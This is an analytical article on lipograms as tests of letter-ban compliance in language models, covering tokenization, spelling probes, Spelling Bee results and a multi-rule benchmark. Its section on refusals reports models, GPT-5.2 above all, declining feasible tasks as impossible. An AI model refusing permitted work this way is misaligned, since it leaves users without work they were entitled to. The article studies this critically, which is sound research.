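# Lipograms as a test of constraint following in language models, and the workarounds that pass for compliance

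## What a lipogram is and what it tests in a language model

A lipogram is a text written without one or more chosen letters. The name comes from a Greek word for leaving out a letter. In the sixth century BCE, the poet Lasus of Hermione, who disliked the letter sigma, wrote a hymn and an ode without it. For most of their history, lipograms were mostly written by poets, novelists and players of word games, but researchers now also set them as a task for large language models. The model receives an ordinary request, such as to write a story or describe elephants, together with a banned letter. A short program can then search the output for that letter. This check is convenient, but it is also the test's weak point, because some outputs pass it without being ordinary text in properly spelled words.

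### Human lipograms and their lapses

The best-known lipogram in English is *Gadsby* (1939), a novel of more than 50,000 words in which the American writer Ernest Vincent Wright avoided "e", the most common letter in the language. Wright said his main difficulty was the past tense, because most English verbs form it with "-ed", so he used phrases like "did walk" instead. He could not mention any number between six and thirty, and by one count he could use only about 250 of the 500 most common English words. He also rewrote famous lines to avoid the letter, changing Keats's "a thing of beauty is a joy forever" to "a charming thing is a joy always".

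Wright's book partly inspired Georges Perec's *La Disparition* (1969), a French novel without the letter "e". Perec belonged to Oulipo, a group of writers who worked under rules they invented. Avoiding "e" meant he couldn't use *je*, *et* or *le*. Gilbert Adair kept the ban in his English translation, *A Void*, so he couldn't use "the", "me" or "be". The Spanish translators banned "a" instead.

Even careful human writers slip. Wright said he tied down the "e" key of his typewriter while completing the final manuscript, yet the 1939 printing contains "the" three times and "officers" once. Writers also change spellings to fit the rule. Perec's *Les Revenentes* (1972) reverses the rule of his earlier novel and uses no vowel except "e", which makes it a lipogram in all the others. Its title misspells "revenantes", and Perec took further liberties with French spelling inside the book. A verse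 recorded by the American anthologist Willard Espy goes further and drops every "o". It opens "N mnk t gd t rb", for "No monk too good to rob".

Wright applied his ban on "e" to the full word behind an abbreviation, which made it stricter than a search for the letter. He refused to write "Mr." because "mister" has an "e", but he allowed "Dr." because "doctor" does not.

### How a language model writes

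A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is often a whole word and often a piece of one, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, give the standard description. For any sequence of tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

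P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Two features of this procedure matter for lipograms. The first is that the model chooses a token at each step, while the rule concerns letters. To follow the rule, the model must have learned which tokens contain which letters.

The other is that a model ordinarily generates text only forward, so each token stays in place and limits what can follow. Suppose that "e" is banned and a story has reached the words "Our bus was to start at half past". None of these words contains an "e", but only the hours two, four and six can complete the phrase. A human writer who wanted the bus to leave at half past seven could go back and rewrite the sentence. A model that generates in the ordinary way must either use one of those three hours or continue the sentence oddly.

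### Hard and soft constraints

A ban on a letter is a hard constraint, which a text either satisfies or breaks. A request for a formal tone is a soft constraint, because one text can meet it better than another and readers may disagree about how well each does. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, built a benchmark from 36 hard constraints and rejected "maintain formal tone throughout" because checking it requires a judgement of style. The benchmark's instruction for the letter ban is that the response must not contain the given letter anywhere, followed by "No exceptions." The check tests only whether the letter occurs in the text.

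The benchmark also gives each response a partial score between 0 and 1. A response of 48 words where the rule demanded 50 fails but scores about 0.96. For the letter ban, the average partial score across 15 models was 48.6 percentage points higher than the share of responses that passed. For the rule that a response must include certain words, the difference was only 2.1 points. Vasileva takes a large difference as a sign that a model has understood a rule but failed to follow it throughout the response. That is plausible for a letter ban, but any English text is mostly free of any one letter, so the partial score can be high even when the model does little to avoid the letter. It is safer to conclude only that near misses are common on this rule, and that under a hard constraint a response with one "e" in two hundred words still fails.

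### Why researchers use it

The rule takes one sentence to state and no specialist knowledge to understand. A program can check it exactly, so researchers don't have to pay human readers or risk the errors of a second language model acting as judge. The program can also detect a breach at the token where it happens, without waiting for the end of the text, because nothing written later can remove an "e" that is already there. Melcer and colleagues rely on this property when they define the errors that their methods must avoid. Many other rules lack it. If a text must contain exactly three paragraphs, for example, a program can't count it as a failure after one paragraph, because the model may still write two more.

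Researchers can also make the task easier or harder by changing the banned letter. Hardly anyone would notice a ban on "z", while a ban on "e" removes about half of the most common words. In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* under various bans. They found little loss of meaning for letters up to the frequency of "u", about 3.6% of English letters, and a growing loss above it. Results for different letters are therefore not interchangeable. The benchmark of 36 rules drew its banned letters from the fifth to the fifteenth most frequent in English, which excludes "e", the hardest letter to avoid, so its success rates don't show how well models can write without it.

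The task is interesting mainly because the rule conflicts throughout with the patterns the model learned in training. Training on ordinary text gives high probability to ordinary continuations, and in English these are full of "the", "he", "were" and verbs in "-ed". A model can satisfy an instruction to include the word "telephone" by using it once, but a ban on "e" applies at every step, and at many steps the most likely token is forbidden. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related difficulty. It tests models on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players form words from a given set of letters. A word may satisfy every condition of the puzzle and still receive a low probability from the model because its combination of letters is unusual.

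### Three abilities in one test

Writing a lipogram requires at least three abilities at once. The model must detect which words contain the banned letter, such as the "e" in "people". It must find other words with the same meaning, or rephrase the sentence when no single word will do, as Wright did when he described a horse-drawn fire engine without "horse", "fire" or "engine". And it must keep applying the rule until the text ends.

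Each of these abilities can fail on its own. Wright knew how to spell "the" and had shown throughout 50,000 words that he could write around it, so his three lapses with that word were failures of the third ability alone. A model that writes "people" in its first sentence is harder to diagnose, because the letter check returns the same "fail" whether the model lacks a usable record of the spelling, has the record but finds no substitute with a competitive probability, or has both but fails to apply the rule at that step.

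The point where a text first breaks the rule is weak evidence of which ability failed. Among 4,022 responses that attempted the ban and broke it, Vasileva found that 70.6% of violations fell in the first fifth of the response, and concluded that models tend to use the banned letter almost at once or not at all. This is evidence against the idea that models begin well and gradually forget the rule, but it isn't conclusive, because a steady and fairly high chance of error at each word would also put most first errors near the beginning. To tell the abilities apart, researchers need to test spelling and word choice separately, alongside the lipogram.

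### How rare an accidental lipogram is

The letter "e" makes up roughly 12% of the letters in ordinary English, but because most words have several letters, a ban on it rules out a much larger share of words. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that 37.54% of the words in *The Great Gatsby* contain an "e".

Now draw ten words at random from the novel, each independently of the others. The chance that all ten are free of "e" is

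0.6246¹⁰ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%, one attempt in 110. For twenty words it is about one in 12,000. For a hundred words, a modest paragraph, it is about 4 in 10²¹. Melcer and colleagues state the general form: if each token has a probability p of breaking the rule, a text of d tokens comes out clean with a probability of about (1 − p)ᵈ, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Length therefore matters as well as the letter. A letter that occurs in only one word out of twenty would be absent from 60% of ten-word draws, but from only 0.6% of hundred-word draws.

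Words in real sentences are not drawn independently, so the true chance can be higher or lower than this figure. Words with "e" come in clumps, which raises it. Fitzgerald's opening sentence has 23 words, of which 14 contain the letter, five of them in a row ("father gave me some advice"). Passages with fewer "e" words than average supply most of the accidental lipograms. If half the passages in a book have an "e" in 20% of their words and the other half in 55%, the average is still 37.5%, but the chance that a ten-word stretch has no "e" rises from 0.9% to about 5%, nearly all of it from the first half. Grammar lowers the chance. An English sentence seldom goes ten words without an article, a pronoun or a past tense, and many of these contain "e", so the letter appears at more regular intervals than it would in random draws.

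More important, someone trying to write a lipogram chooses each word with the rule in mind, not at random, and an early choice can make later ones easier. A story told by "I" about "a man" avoids "he" and "the" for longer than one about "the teacher". The 0.9% is a baseline for a writer who ignores the rule, so a clean paragraph of any substantial length is very good evidence that something in the process responded to the ban.

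A language model can avoid a banned letter without choosing suitable words. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small language model, for a story without "e". In one condition they used masking, which sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero at each step. The story is about a kindly tradesman who seems to be a cobbler, and its second sentence reads: "His daily task was to mak sho'd that N's villagrs' shojs staid sound." The sentence contains no "e", but "mak" and "villagrs'" are just "make" and "villagers'" with the "e" removed, and "shojs" is perhaps a distortion of "shoes". A letter check would pass this sentence just as it would pass one from *A Void*.

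## How a model that reads tokens handles letters

A letter check examines a text character by character, but a language model normally receives the text only as numbers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number.

### From a word to a vector

Most language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes. The vocabulary starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text (an unaccented English letter takes one). An algorithm finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a token, and repeats this many times. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces.

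In an example on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 turns "Here is some text" into 8586, 374, 1063 and 1495. Every word except "is" contains an "e", but the numbers don't reflect this because they only identify entries in the vocabulary.

Tokenizers split words by the frequency of the pieces, not by syllable. According to the online guide *Tokenization*, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". It splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable" when the word stands alone, but keeps it as one token after a space, as in an ordinary sentence. A ten-letter word has nine places to cut, so it could be split in 2⁹ = 512 ways, though the vocabulary won't contain the pieces for all of them.

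The tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, but a model can write that text as a sequence of tokens the tokenizer would never choose. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions cope well with unusual splits of English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this ability varies widely between languages, models and tasks. A model can often write the same forbidden word as several different token sequences, which matters when software enforces a lipogram by blocking some tokens and leaving others.

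The model uses each token's number to look up a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, in a table called the embedding. Training sets the values in this table. A series of layers then transforms each vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The model uses the last vector to score every token that could come next, and no step in this process lists a token's letters.

### How models learn to spell

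Models nevertheless learn much about which letters their tokens contain. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small network to spell out a token from its embedding vector alone. They trained it on part of the vocabulary, tested it on the rest, and found that the vectors contained a surprising amount of information about spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested for the knowledge a lipogram requires, such as whether "star" contains a "t". They found much of it in the embeddings, and more in those of larger models.

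Models likely learn some spelling from variation in how the tokenizer splits related text. A model that sees "unbelievable" sometimes as one token and sometimes as three can learn that both are the same word, and so learn how the single token begins. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, traced spelling knowledge to four main factors. Two of them, the merge rules and the constraints of the spelling system, arise from tokenization. The other two are syntax and the meanings associated with parts of words. Syntax can reveal spelling because a token that behaves like a past tense probably ends in "-ed".

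Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is stored in the embedding. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models of about seven billion parameters to spell single tokens of five or more letters. Llama-3-8B spelled 94.41% of them correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. In three of the four models, the probes predicted the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but they did worse with each later letter. In the higher layers, they could predict almost every letter. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the model rebuilds most of a spelling in its layers when it has to spell.

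Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, attributed more of the knowledge to the embedding. They placed words in a sentence that contained no question, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and probed 16 open models at the word itself. In every model, the probes predicted the word's first, last and most frequent letter better than crude facts such as word length did. About 70% of this signal was already in the embedding. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of words. Hiraoka and Inui excluded words of several tokens because a separate final "s" reveals the last letter. Acharya and colleagues kept them, but acknowledge that their probes may partly have recognised the last token, which requires no general knowledge of spelling.

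When researchers asked a model for a word's last letter, a second signal appeared at the position where the answer was due. It grew with model size, but only in the later layers. In contrast, most of the signal for whether a word contains a given letter was present without the question. This is encouraging for lipograms, since nobody asks a model about each word as it writes. But a probe can succeed at reading information that the model doesn't use. These probes also examined words already in the prompt, while a model writing a lipogram must judge words it hasn't yet written.

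### Knowing letters and using them

Tests of behaviour show a wide gap between recognising letters and manipulating them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, compared ordinary token-based models with models that read single bytes, and therefore English letters. They gave both kinds some practice on similar exercises before the test. These are the scores for the largest models, with three billion parameters:

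| Task | Token model, real words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, real words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spell it out | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Say whether it contains a letter | 78.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Substitute a letter | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100 |

The scores for containing a letter are rescaled so that guessing earns zero, so 78.6 means about 89% of the answers were right. The byte models had a different training recipe and used more computation, so access to individual letters doesn't fully explain their lead. The first two columns are better evidence because they come from the same model. It could delete letters from random strings almost perfectly but failed with most real words. Random strings break into shorter tokens, so the model sees their letters more directly. The strings may also be shorter than the words, since the one sample Wang and colleagues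 print is "bdj".

Word length also complicates other evidence that tokenization causes letter errors. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found that several open models were close to perfect at identifying whether a string contains a given letter. When the models had to count the characters in English words without reasoning first, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute the fall to tokenization, but words with more tokens are usually longer too. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, and found that the number of tokens was only weakly related to success at counting a letter. Word length and the correct count mattered more. When the models had to locate a letter, however, their accuracy fell as the token containing it grew longer.

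A model may also encode the right answer and still give the wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models that scored close to chance when counting letters. Probes could read the correct count from earlier layers, and swapping internal vectors between prompts revealed late components that lowered the correct answer's score. Acharya and colleagues give a reason to be careful with the probes, though not with the swaps, because in their own first set of words a probe could guess the count partly from word length, since a word needs room for three copies of a letter. This evidence comes from counting, but if something similar happens in lipograms, a model may encode the "e" in "people" and write the word anyway.

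*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds each token's spelling to its vector. This makes a model better at counting and locating letters, but the model still fails every time it has to write a word backwards.

### The Spelling Bee puzzles

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bryan Tuck and Rakesh Verma have models produce words under a rule, which tests the skill a lipogram needs more directly than questions about words do. They use *New York Times* puzzles that give seven letters, and the solver lists words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include one compulsory letter. With A, G, I, L, N, O and W, where W is compulsory, "wagon" counts and "along" doesn't. Each valid answer is in effect a one-word lipogram that avoids the other 19 letters.

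Tuck and Verma used 58 daily puzzles from June and July 2025, with an average of 47 accepted words each. They tested five Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Across 39 configurations, they varied the token budget (about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000) and, for every model except GPT-5-mini, whether it reasoned in writing before answering. For each word, they also had the success rate of 10,000 human solvers, though the solvers could use hints.

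Precision (P) is the share of a model's words that the newspaper accepts, and recall (R) is the share of accepted words that the model finds. F1 = 2PR / (P + R) combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Model, best configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.888 | 0.680 | 0.761 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.851 | 0.574 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.233 | 0.343 |
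| Qwen3-14B | 0.768 | 0.184 | 0.289 |

Most of the gap is in recall. GPT-5-mini found 77.6% of the words that use all seven letters, and Qwen3-32B found 15.8%. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better, with F1 rising from 0.187 at 4 billion parameters to 0.343 at 32 billion. That gain was smaller than the gap between the largest Qwen3 model and either of the other two models.

No configuration listed a word with a letter from outside the seven. The wrong answers were strings that the newspaper doesn't accept, and many weren't words at all. A dictionary of about 259,000 entries contained only 13.3% of the distinct wrong answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 64.6% of those from GPT-5-mini. The Qwen3 models often invented words, and a check of the letters alone would pass all of them.

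Reasoning before the answer improved F1 in every model that Tuck and Verma tested both ways. At its best budgets, Haiku rose from 0.360 to 0.680. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model found no valid word in about half of its attempts. Increasing the token budget had less consistent effects. It made little difference to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the 14-billion-parameter model got worse. The 30-billion-parameter model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, rose from 0.058 to 0.310 between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and then levelled off, while Haiku and GPT-5-mini kept improving.

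The words that models missed were often easy for people. Human solvers found "data" 91.1% of the time, while the models found it in 6.2% of attempts. "Loll", "illicit", "papa", "momma" and "acai" showed similar gaps. Across all words, the correlations between human and model difficulty were modest, ranging from 0.28 to 0.42. Word length also affected models more than people. Human success fell by a factor of 1.3 between four-letter words and words of seven or more letters, while model recall fell by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 71 in the worst.

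Tuck and Verma hypothesize that models give too little probability to unusual letter patterns and struggle to check many letters at once, but they didn't test either idea. They did test token count. Within the Qwen3 family, token count had almost no relation to success after they controlled for word length (a partial correlation of −0.004), whereas word length was still related to success after they controlled for token count (−0.399).

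The Qwen3 runs used a repetition penalty, which may have added to the misses. The penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, so it could make a word like "papa" less likely if the model writes it by repeating a token. But it can't be the whole explanation. The published miss rate for "loll" implies that Haiku and GPT-5-mini, which ran on default settings, missed it in at least 25 of their 27 attempts.

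### The planning difficulty

Even perfect knowledge of spelling wouldn't be enough for a lipogram, because a phrase made of allowed words can have few or no allowed endings, as "half past" did in the story about the bus. "Last but not" has a similar problem under a ban on "e", since its only natural ending is "least". A model needs to avoid the phrase before it writes "last", even though that word contains no banned letter.

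A writer with perfect foresight would weigh each possible next word by two factors:

weight = P(word | text so far) × P(the rest contains no "e" | text so far, word)

Suppose a model gives "last" a probability of 0.6 and "finally" 0.4, and the chance of completing the sentence without an "e" is 0.02 after "last" and 0.5 after "finally". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of success gives 0.012 and 0.2, so to follow the rule, the model should choose "finally" about 94% of the time. A model with the rule in its prompt could in principle make this adjustment itself, but it would have to account for text it hasn't yet generated.

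Researchers have looked for this kind of anticipation in rhyming verse. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words before it. A model that writes "an" because "elephant" is coming does both. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more cautious. In three model families, they could read the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break, but replacing those vectors showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. The other models relied on the earlier rhyme word throughout. A rhyme also gives the model a particular sound to aim for at a known place, while a letter ban only rules out endings, throughout the text. Planning a rhyme is therefore weak evidence that a model can anticipate "least".

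### Drafting before the answer

A model that reasons in writing can also fix violations before it answers. The letter check covers only the final answer, so the model could draft "last but not least", notice the "e" and replace the phrase with "finally". It could also spell out words it is unsure of, with spaces between the letters so that each letter is a separate token. This method is plausible given the high spelling scores that Hiraoka and Inui found and the token models' success with random strings.

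The evidence that it works is indirect. The Spelling Bee gains are large, but they came from listing fewer unacceptable words and more accepted ones. They can't have come from catching forbidden letters, because the models listed no words containing them even without reasoning. Haiku's lists became 19% shorter as its F1 nearly doubled, which would fit drafting words and discarding some, but Tuck and Verma didn't analyse the reasoning itself.

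Larni and colleagues got mixed results from reasoning on other letter tasks. It made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on tasks where the model already scored near the maximum, and it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. DeepSeek-R1-32B did better on several tasks in its "thinking" setting, but its "non-thinking" setting doesn't turn reasoning off, so that comparison is weak evidence about drafting.

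None of these tasks involved revising prose. A model can delete a doubtful word from a Spelling Bee list without affecting the others, but in a sentence it has to find a replacement that fits the grammar and meaning, and sometimes rewrite the surrounding words.

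## How well models obey when they are only asked

The simplest way to get a lipogram from a model is to state the rule in the prompt and leave the model's generation untouched. In 2024, Melcer and colleagues wrote that large language models often fail at this task, and that vowels tend to be harder to avoid than other letters. By then researchers had begun using programs to check whether models followed many kinds of instruction. Vasileva traces the practice to IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 25 types of rule and at most three in a prompt, and mentions COLLIE, from 2024, which builds its rules from a formal grammar. Her own benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, appeared in August 2026 as a single-author preprint. It records how often 15 models broke a letter ban and sorts the failures by type.

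### Why a letter is harder to avoid than a word

For each prompt, a program picks a topic, such as renewable energy, and between one and twelve of the 36 rules. It rejects combinations that no text could satisfy, except for a separate set that Vasileva deliberately made impossible. She gave each model 4,527 prompts, with no advice on how to plan the answer. The models had to place the answer between two tags so that the checking program could ignore everything else.

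The benchmark's stated range of letters runs from about "i" to about "w" in the usual frequency orderings. Vasileva's examples of failures include bans on "k" and "j", which are much rarer, so some prompts may have been easier than the stated range implies.

When the letter ban was the only rule, the models passed 47% of the time. They passed 98% of the time when the only rule was to avoid a particular word, and did about as well when they had to include certain words (98%) or write without digits (99%).

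Models could be equally reliable at each point of difficulty and still produce this gap. Suppose that a letter would normally occur in 15 words of an answer, and that a model avoids each of these 95% of the time. The chance that the whole answer is clean is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

which is close to the observed 47%. A forbidden word might come up once in the answer, or never, so a model with the same 95% reliability would pass at least 95% of the time. The figure of 15 is only an illustration, and the real average mixes very different models.

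A letter ban also depends on knowledge of spelling, whereas a forbidden word appears in the prompt itself.

### What the failures consist of

Vasileva sorted all 5,267 failures to obey the letter ban, including those from prompts with several rules. In 4,022 of them (76%), the model attempted the task and used the letter in its text, which she calls a genuine failure. Another 989 (19%) were refusals, in which the model declared the task infeasible and used the letter while explaining why. In 210 cases (4%), the model used the banned letter when it restated the rule. The remaining 46 were artifacts of how the check handles upper and lower case.

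The last column gives the median position of the first violation among genuine failures, where 0 is the start of the response and 1 is the end.

| Model | Genuine | Refusal | Restatement | Case | Total | Median position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 58 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 77 | 0.242 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 72 | 28 | 46 | 0 | 146 | 0.012 |
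| Claude 4.6 Opus | 156 | 1 | 32 | 0 | 189 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 144 | 56 | 3 | 1 | 204 | 0.232 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 235 | 1 | 52 | 0 | 288 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 409 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 409 | 0.105 |
| Grok 4.1 | 427 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 427 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 34 | 397 | 0 | 0 | 431 | 0.439 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 394 | 0 | 46 | 16 | 456 | 0.029 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 455 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 465 | 0.159 |
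| Llama 3.1 70B | 485 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 485 | 0.115 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 443 | 0 | 0 | 493 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 511 | 0.134 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 566 | 3 | 30 | 29 | 628 | 0.010 |

GPT-5.5 used the letter in an attempted answer only eight times, so the 47% average is a poor guide to what the best models can do. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light model, failed less often than any model except GPT-5.5. The figures don't cover any models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

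A typical restatement reads "Constraint L1 requires no letter 'k'". The instruction bans the letter "anywhere", so the response breaks the rule even if the essay that follows never uses the letter. These cases are hard to count. Vasileva's first classifier found only eight. She then read some of the supposedly genuine failures, found that four of the top five were restatements, and widened the search to phrases like "avoiding the letter" near the start of a response. Her description of this step gives a final count of 114 restatements, but her table lists 210, so the number is approximate.

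Some models restate the constraint at the end. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a model could write a whole essay without "j" and then fail because it added a note saying it had avoided the letter "j". Such notes caused 375 failures of the letter ban in that version, including 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's, and so penalised models that had done what the prompt asked. Vasileva fixed this by checking only the text between the answer tags.

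Three models often left the tags out. DeepSeek V4 Pro used them in 73% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%. When the tags were missing, the program checked the whole response, including any written reasoning. A model can hardly reason about avoiding "r" without writing "r", so some of the genuine failures in these three rows probably come from the reasoning rather than the answer.

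Claude 4.7 Opus also had a larger token budget than the other models, 16,384 per response instead of 4,096. With the smaller budget, it ranked tenth across all the rules instead of second.

### What refusals do to a score

GPT-5.2 refused in 443 of its 493 failures, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in one of its 288. Every failure scores zero, but a user would usually get an explanation from GPT-5.2 that the task can't be done, and an essay with a slip in it from Claude.

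Vasileva doesn't give the number of letter-ban prompts per model, but her other figures allow an estimate. Across prompts with any number of rules, 51% of responses obeyed the ban. If the 5,267 failures are the other 49%, there were about 10,750 responses, or 717 per model. GPT-5.2 would then have passed 31% of the prompts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 60%. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.2 would have passed 224 of 274 attempts, or 82%, which puts it ahead of Claude, still at 60%. The percentages depend on the estimate, but GPT-5.2 moves ahead for any number of prompts above about 540 per model, and there were at least 628, because DeepSeek failed that many.

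The 31% is how often a user who asks GPT-5.2 for a lipogram gets one, and the 82% is how often the model succeeds when it tries. Neither figure cleanly measures skill. GPT-5.2 may have refused requests to omit the most common letters and attempted those for rarer ones, in which case the 82% overstates its skill.

Many of these refusals also rest on the mistaken belief that the task is impossible, since the benchmark's program removes impossible combinations before it builds the ordinary prompts. Vasileva observes that refusals become less common as GPT models improve, and suggests that stronger models learn to tell a difficult task from an impossible one. For the letter ban, refusals fell from 443 in GPT-5.2 to 50 in GPT-5.5. But genuine failures also fell, from 50 to 8, so refusals still make up 86% of the combined total for GPT-5.5.

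Even a refusal can pass a letter check. "I cannot do this" contains no "e", "r", "l" or "u", so it would pass under a ban on any of them. Vasileva's four categories cover only failures, and she doesn't mention such refusals in her audit of passing responses.

### Where the first violation falls

To explain why 70.6% of first violations fall in the first fifth of the response, Vasileva proposes a "vocabulary collision at generation onset".

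A constant risk throughout the text can produce the same percentage. If a full response would contain λ violations on average, spread evenly, the share of first violations that fall in the first fifth is

(1 − e^(−λ/5)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

(e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). For λ = 6 this comes to 70%, so the figure doesn't show that the start of a response is riskier than the rest.

But one constant risk can't explain all the results. At six violations per response, it would leave only about one response in 400 clean, but around half were. There must be at least two kinds of response, some in which the letter keeps turning up and others in which the model avoids it almost completely. Vasileva's conclusion that models use the letter almost at once or not at all fairly describes that mixture. The mixture probably arises because models and letters differ, since GPT-5.5 rarely slips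 and "i" is far harder to avoid than "w", so explaining it doesn't require anything special to happen at the onset.

The early violations may also include restatements that the classifier missed. The median first violation falls within the first 5% of the response for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and the three Claude models, which are also the only models with 30 or more restatements. For the other nine models for which Vasileva gives a median, it falls between 10.5% and 43.9% of the way through. GPT-5.4 Pro typically first breaks the constraint almost halfway through, though this is based on only 34 failures.

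### Adding more rules

Models follow most rules less reliably as the number of rules in a prompt grows. On average, a model followed a single rule 72% of the time, and each further rule cut that rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight rules in the prompt, models followed each rule about 41% of the time on average, and all eight only 5.7% of the time.

The letter ban seems to be an exception, with a pass rate of 47% on its own and 45% among eight or more rules. Vasileva counts it among three rules that are "immune" to added rules, but her own theory implies that added rules should hurt it badly. She says that rules needing sustained tracking degrade fastest, and she lists the letter ban as one of them. She measures sustained tracking by the difference between the partial score and the pass rate, and the letter ban has one of the largest differences of all 36 rules.

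She explains the apparent immunity as a survivorship effect, in which the model either uses the forbidden letter at the start or is already past the risk, so added rules have little further effect. But the position of the first violation describes only the responses that failed, and doesn't by itself explain why the share of failures stays about the same. Early violations could become more frequent as the prompt grows longer, just as late ones could. Testing the explanation would require the positions separately for each number of rules.

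The pass rate was 47% with one rule and 45% with eight or more, but 51% overall, so it must have been higher than 51% somewhere between two and seven rules. Adding a few rules apparently made the ban easier to satisfy.

This has two plausible explanations. Other rules can shorten the answer, such as one requiring an exact length between 40 and 60 words, and a shorter answer offers fewer chances to slip. The program that builds the prompts may also have changed the mix of banned letters. It rejects a combination if the banned letter occurs in a word that another rule requires, which happens more often with common letters. Counting all reasons for rejection, it discarded about 32% of combinations with four rules and 98% with twelve, so the bans left in long prompts were probably on rarer letters. Vasileva checked that long prompts didn't contain harder types of rule, but that check wouldn't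 detect a change in the letters. Either effect could hide a real drop in compliance caused by the added rules.

### Asking for a plan, a check or another try

Vasileva also tested three ways of asking more carefully, each on three models and across all the rules together. The first, an instruction to plan before writing, made no consistent difference compared with a prompt that had the same token budget but no such instruction. The larger budget alone helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, which began failing more than half of the prompts at five rules instead of three.

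In the second test, each model received its own answer with a request to check and revise it. The share of prompts with every rule satisfied rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The last test drew five answers and counted a success if any of them passed. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate could have risen by just over 50 points at most. It rose by 22 to 24 points, even though nearly all the answers differed. A model that fails a prompt tends to fail it again, so drawing more samples helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Vasileva doesn't give separate results for the letter ban, where a second look might help more than it does with an exact character count.

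### When rules conflict

The impossible prompts, such as those that ban "e" but require the word "telephone", show which rule models follow when they can't follow both. When a letter ban conflicted with a required word, models included the word 73–100% of the time and kept the ban 0–7% of the time. They still included the word more often than they kept the ban when Vasileva added two to six compatible rules.

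Another prompt banned "r" and asked for a ranking of a rabbit, a raccoon, a raven, a rooster, a ram and a robin. Models solved the ranking 33% of the time and obeyed the ban 7% of the time. This surprised Vasileva, because added rules usually hurt performance on ranking puzzles more than on letter bans. She suggests that a model follows whichever rule took more planning, but notes that the result is based on three prompts.

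Part of the apparent preference for the required word may simply come from refusals, which are common among the GPT models. A response passes "include telephone" if it contains the word once, in any context. A refusal that says the model can't write "telephone" without an "e" therefore passes the inclusion rule and breaks the ban, even though the model hasn't favored one rule over the other.

### Single sentences in Italian

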